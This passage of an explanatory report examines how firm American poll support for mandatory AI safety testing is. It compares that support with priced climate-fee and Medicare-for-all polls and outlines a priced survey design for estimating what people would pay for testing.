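| People who trust AI | about 77% | about 16% |
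| Everyone else | about 81% | about 6% |

People who trusted AI were almost three times as likely to choose speed, but more than three-quarters of them still chose the rules. A mandate could therefore keep most of its support even if trust in AI grew considerably. Gallup found trust largely unchanged in June 2026, although the share of adults who called themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68% in a year.

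Heavy AI users are slightly less eager for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of 483 heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of 583 light users and 71% of 253 people who didn't use AI. These differences are only slightly larger than chance would produce, but heavy and light users differed by 10 points in the center's previous survey, in February and March. Heavy users would presumably notice a delayed release more than anyone else, but neither Annenberg nor Gallup has published how heavy users' support for testing changes when a question mentions a delay.

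## How much a trade-off answer commits people to

When 80% of Americans tell Gallup that they would keep AI safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, it is tempting to conclude that most Americans would accept the price of a testing mandate. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. People believe that safety rules really would slow AI down, cost money or help China.
2. They have some price in mind, and it is at least as high as the real one.
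3. The "rules" they want include mandatory testing.
4. They would still give the same answer after a campaign against the law.

The third premise has good support. The second has almost none, because pollsters haven't told people how much a mandate would cost.

### Whether people believe in the trade-off

Someone who thinks a country can have both safe AI and fast AI development gives up nothing by choosing safety. AI polls rarely ask whether people think the two conflict, but polls on climate policy suggest that many doubt this kind of conflict. In Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026), 55% of voters thought that fighting climate change and lowering energy costs were compatible. In April, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether climate change could be fought effectively without significant cuts to Americans'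 standard of living. Only 27% said no, while 41% said yes and 32% weren't sure. If people think about AI in the same way, many of Gallup's 80% may have believed that safety would not slow AI development.

The phrase "even if" is arguably there to make respondents suppose that the downside is real, whatever they expect to happen. Nobody knows how many respondents do this.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." The statement mentions the slowdown, so people could hardly agree with it while assuming the pace would stay the same. Only 48.9% said AI was developing too fast. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 22% supported regulation that slows AI without saying it was developing too fast. Some of them may have agreed only because it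 is easier to agree with such a statement than to disagree. The 48.9% saw a slowdown as a benefit, so their support doesn't show that they would give anything up for regulation.

### "Slower" without a number

The phrase "more slowly" in Gallup's question could mean a delay of a week or a decade. Quinnipiac's question about standards that slow AI development was equally vague, and Change Research asked about potentially losing the lead to China without saying by how much. No known AI question specifies how many dollars a month a testing mandate would cost a household, how many months it would delay a new model or how many jobs it would eliminate, though someone may have asked one privately. The costs-only poll on SB 1047 mentioned fines in the tens of millions of dollars, but companies would have paid them rather than households.

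Polls about a pause come closest to stating a specific delay. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov polled Americans about it, and according to Rethink Priorities, a research organization, between 58% and 61% supported a pause. Rethink Priorities' own survey, which used more neutral wording, found 51% in support and 25% opposed. Six months is probably longer than many safety tests would take. But the delay was the purpose of the pause, so its supporters weren't accepting six months in exchange for something else.

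In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 89% supported independent review of powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Blocking a release is the longest delay a law can cause, yet support was only 9 points lower. However, the question told people that the blocked system was risky. It would be a harder test of their patience to ask whether they would accept months of delay to check a model that turned out to be safe.

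Respondents may have imagined a trivial cost, as opponents of a mandate can argue, but they may equally have imagined one that was too high. If testing cost a company with 50 million subscribers $100 million a year (both numbers are invented), passing on the whole cost would add $2 a year to each subscription, or about 17 cents a month. Anyone who pictured an extra $20 a month and still chose safety accepted a far larger price increase than the law would cause in this example. The calculation leaves out lost jobs and the lost benefits of delayed models, which are much harder to estimate.

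### What a stated price does to support for climate policy

The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and the AP-NORC polling center have asked Americans since 2016 what they would pay to fight climate change. Respondents suppose that Congress is going to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly energy costs by a stated amount. A computer picks the amount at random, so this is the type of split sample that AI polling lacks. AP-NORC (2025) gives the results for September 2025, with about 500 people in each group:

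| Added cost per month | Support | Neither | Oppose | Support in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 22% | 40% | 52% |
| $10 | 30% | 28% | 42% | 35% |
| $20 | 29% | 28% | 42% | 37% |
| $40 | 24% | 27% | 48% | 32% |
| $75 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 27% |
| $100 | 22% | 31% | 47% | 31% |

Support was 16 points lower at $100 than at $1, with a margin of error of about 8 points after allowing for weighting. The price clearly mattered, but less than one might expect from a hundredfold increase. Most of the lost support went to "neither" rather than to opposition.

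Support may fall more when people learn that they will pay anything at all. In the same survey, 56% supported taxing companies for their carbon emissions, 18 points more than supported a $1 household fee. Companies would probably pass some of that tax on to their customers, but people weren't told this in the question. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two policies differed and no group considered a $0 household fee.

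The most recent poll surveyed 3,424 adults from July 7 to 24, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Most people still refused a monthly fee, but 62% wanted companies to pay a carbon tax (EPIC, 2026, *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate*). The average American was willing to pay about $29 a month, compared with about $30 a year earlier (EPIC, 2025). After adjusting for inflation, $29 was the lowest amount in the series.

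The average can be $29 a month even though most people refuse to pay, because a minority would pay a lot. In 2025, the 22% who supported a $100 fee were enough to bring the average to $22 by themselves. A politician who heard only the average might wrongly expect a $20 fee to pass easily.

People also seem more generous when they choose the amount themselves. When Napolitan News Service asked voters how much they would personally pay each year to reduce climate change, 38% said they would pay nothing, but at least 55% chose $50 or more. In AP-NORC's poll, 38% supported a fee of $1 a month, or $12 a year. The samples and questions differed, though, and people can be willing to contribute but still oppose a law that makes them do it. A poll on AI testing should therefore ask whether people support a law requiring the tests.

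AP-NORC has also tested how price affects people's preference for American technology over Chinese technology. In 2025, it asked people to choose between an American electric car and a similar but cheaper Chinese one, with the price difference assigned at random. Sixty-six percent chose the American car when it cost $500 more, and 48% chose it when it cost $5,000 more. Buying a car is very different from setting national policy, but AI pollsters could be just as specific about how testing would affect the US lead over China. People who would accept a lead three months shorter might not accept falling two years behind.

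### Why the climate figures may not carry over to AI

There are good reasons to expect a small charge on households to reduce support for AI testing less than it reduces support for climate policy. If the drop were as large, it could turn a large majority in favor of testing into a minority.

Companies would be the first to pay for mandatory testing, and the climate polls suggest that people much prefer this. They seem to feel the same about AI companies' other costs. In the 2026 poll, 73% wanted data centers to pay for upgrades to the electric grid. Opponents of a mandate would have to convince people that their own bills would rise to cover the cost of testing.

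Carbon fees also have far more opponents than AI safety standards. In 2025, 40% opposed a fee of just $1 a month, so many of them probably disliked the policy itself, not the amount. Only 9% opposed the AI safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll. Hardly anyone wants a higher energy bill, but many people want AI to slow down, so they may not see slower development as a drawback. They may still dislike higher prices or lost jobs as much as anyone else.

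Some people may also think AI's dangers justify a very high price. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person. A 1% risk spread over two decades could justify spending 5% of national income a year to reduce it. This is an argument about what people should be willing to pay at a given level of risk, not a survey result, and voters who think the risk is tiny would reach a much lower figure.

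### Whether "rules" include testing

Gallup's safety option didn't mention testing, but 72% of the same respondents said that independent experts should test AI systems before release. Since 80% chose safety rules over speed, at least 52% must have wanted both the rules and the tests.

People may want experts to test AI without wanting a law that requires it, but other polls have asked about a requirement directly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that likely voters in June 2026 preferred required review before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that in ARI's poll of Republican voters, 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% preferred no testing.

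The premise is weaker for particular bills. A voter who wants independent testing might still object to government evaluators working inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, or to a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act.

### Whether the answer would survive a campaign

Support for health reform shows how quickly a majority can disappear. In January 2019, the health research organization KFF asked about Medicare-for-all, a government health plan that would cover everyone. Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie (2019) found that 56% favored it, and Medical Xpress (2019) gives the support after various arguments:

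| What people heard about the plan | Support |
|---|---|
| No argument | 56% |
| It would guarantee health insurance as a right | 71% |
| It would eliminate premiums and reduce out-of-pocket costs | 67% |
| It could raise taxes | 37% |
| It would threaten the current Medicare program | 32% |
| It could delay care | 26% |

Net support ranged from +45 to −44. The objections, as Medical Xpress describes them, did not include how much taxes would rise or how long people would wait. Objections without these figures were therefore enough to reduce support by 19 to 30 points. This is evidence against the view that AI safety rules stay popular only because pollsters leave out the numbers. The rules may instead stay popular because people expect to suffer personally from a delay in medical care but not from a delay in AI development.

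An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2019) argued that KFF's arguments were biased or one-sided, and that a public debate would give people a deeper understanding of the plan. In a real campaign, voters who heard about higher taxes would probably also hear that they would no longer pay premiums. But the Maryland surveys gave both sides equal time, which a campaign doesn't guarantee. If opponents of a testing law spent far more on advertising than supporters, many voters might hear mostly about its costs, as in the SB 1047 question that mentioned only costs and found 28% support.

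Most supporters of Medicare-for-all also didn't know how it would work, according to Altman's *Even Supporters May Not Understand Medicare-for-All*. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 67% of supporters thought they could keep their current insurance. Opponents can win over people like these just by telling them what is in the plan. Supporters of AI testing may be mistaken too, perhaps believing that the tests are quick or that they reliably find every danger.

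Support also fell after people heard objections in KFF's newer polls. In June 2025, KFF (2025) found that most people had heard little or nothing about the expiring tax credits that help people buy health insurance. Many initially wanted Congress to extend them, but support fell when they heard that this would require significant federal spending and increase the deficit. That year, even Republicans' support for their own party's tax and spending bill fell. Six in ten initially had a favorable view of it, but that share dropped by at least 20 points, to less than half, after they heard that the bill would leave more people uninsured and reduce funding for local hospitals.

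The best evidence that support for AI testing is firmer comes from the Maryland acceptability ratings, which suggest that only about one supporter in nine was close to undecided. But those surveys didn't include a concrete story of someone harmed by a delay. If a campaign convinced people that tests were keeping new treatments from patients, many more supporters might change their minds.

### How a priced study would work

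Researchers often estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, used contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a hypothetical situation and ask people what they would do, including what they would pay. The climate question is similar. Researchers can also use a conjoint experiment that includes a price among its features. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment didn't include a price, so their 12-point effect for safety can't be converted into dollars.

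For AI testing, respondents would choose between pairs of policies that differ in whether they require tests, how much they add to a household's monthly costs and how many months they delay new models. The researcher would then find the weights that best explain people's choices, using a score for each policy:

score = *a* × testing − *b* × monthly cost in dollars − *d* × delay in months

Here "testing" is 1 if the policy requires tests and 0 if it doesn't. In a standard model, the chance that someone chooses policy A over policy B is

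1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores therefore mean a 50% chance for each policy. The price people would accept for testing is the monthly cost that exactly cancels out its appeal, so that *a* = *b* × price. Dividing both sides by *b* gives

price = *a* / *b*

In words, it is the weight on testing divided by the weight on a dollar of cost. With the invented weights *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.04, the price is 0.6 / 0.04, or $15 a month. The same weights show how often people would choose a testing law over no law if the law caused no delay:

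| Monthly cost of the testing law (invented example) | Difference in score | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.6 | 65% |
| $5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| $15 | 0 | 50% |
| $30 | −0.6 | 35% |

The experiment could also show whether people dislike delay. Suppose each month of delay lowers the score by 0.05. A six-month delay then lowers it by 0.3, and people would pay only (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.04, or $7.50 a month, for the tests. If people want AI to slow down, each month of delay might raise the score by 0.05 instead. They would then pay $22.50 a month for the tests and the delay together.

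Small errors in the weight on cost can change the price a lot. If the data were compatible with any weight from 0.02 to 0.06, the price could be anywhere from $10 to $30.

The $15 average could also mislead in the same way as the climate average. If 30% of people would pay $50 a month and 70% would pay nothing, the average is $15, but most people would reject a law that cost them even $1. The researcher should also publish the share of people who support the law at each price. Because the survey wouldn't charge anyone, some people might accept a price they would resent on a real bill.

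Pollsters could get much of this information from a simpler study that copies the AP-NORC question. They could tell each of five random groups that a testing law would add a different amount to their monthly costs (nothing, 25 cents, $1, $5 or $20), and ask whether they support it. The 25-cent group matters because the real cost might be well under a dollar. With 500 people in each group, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting.
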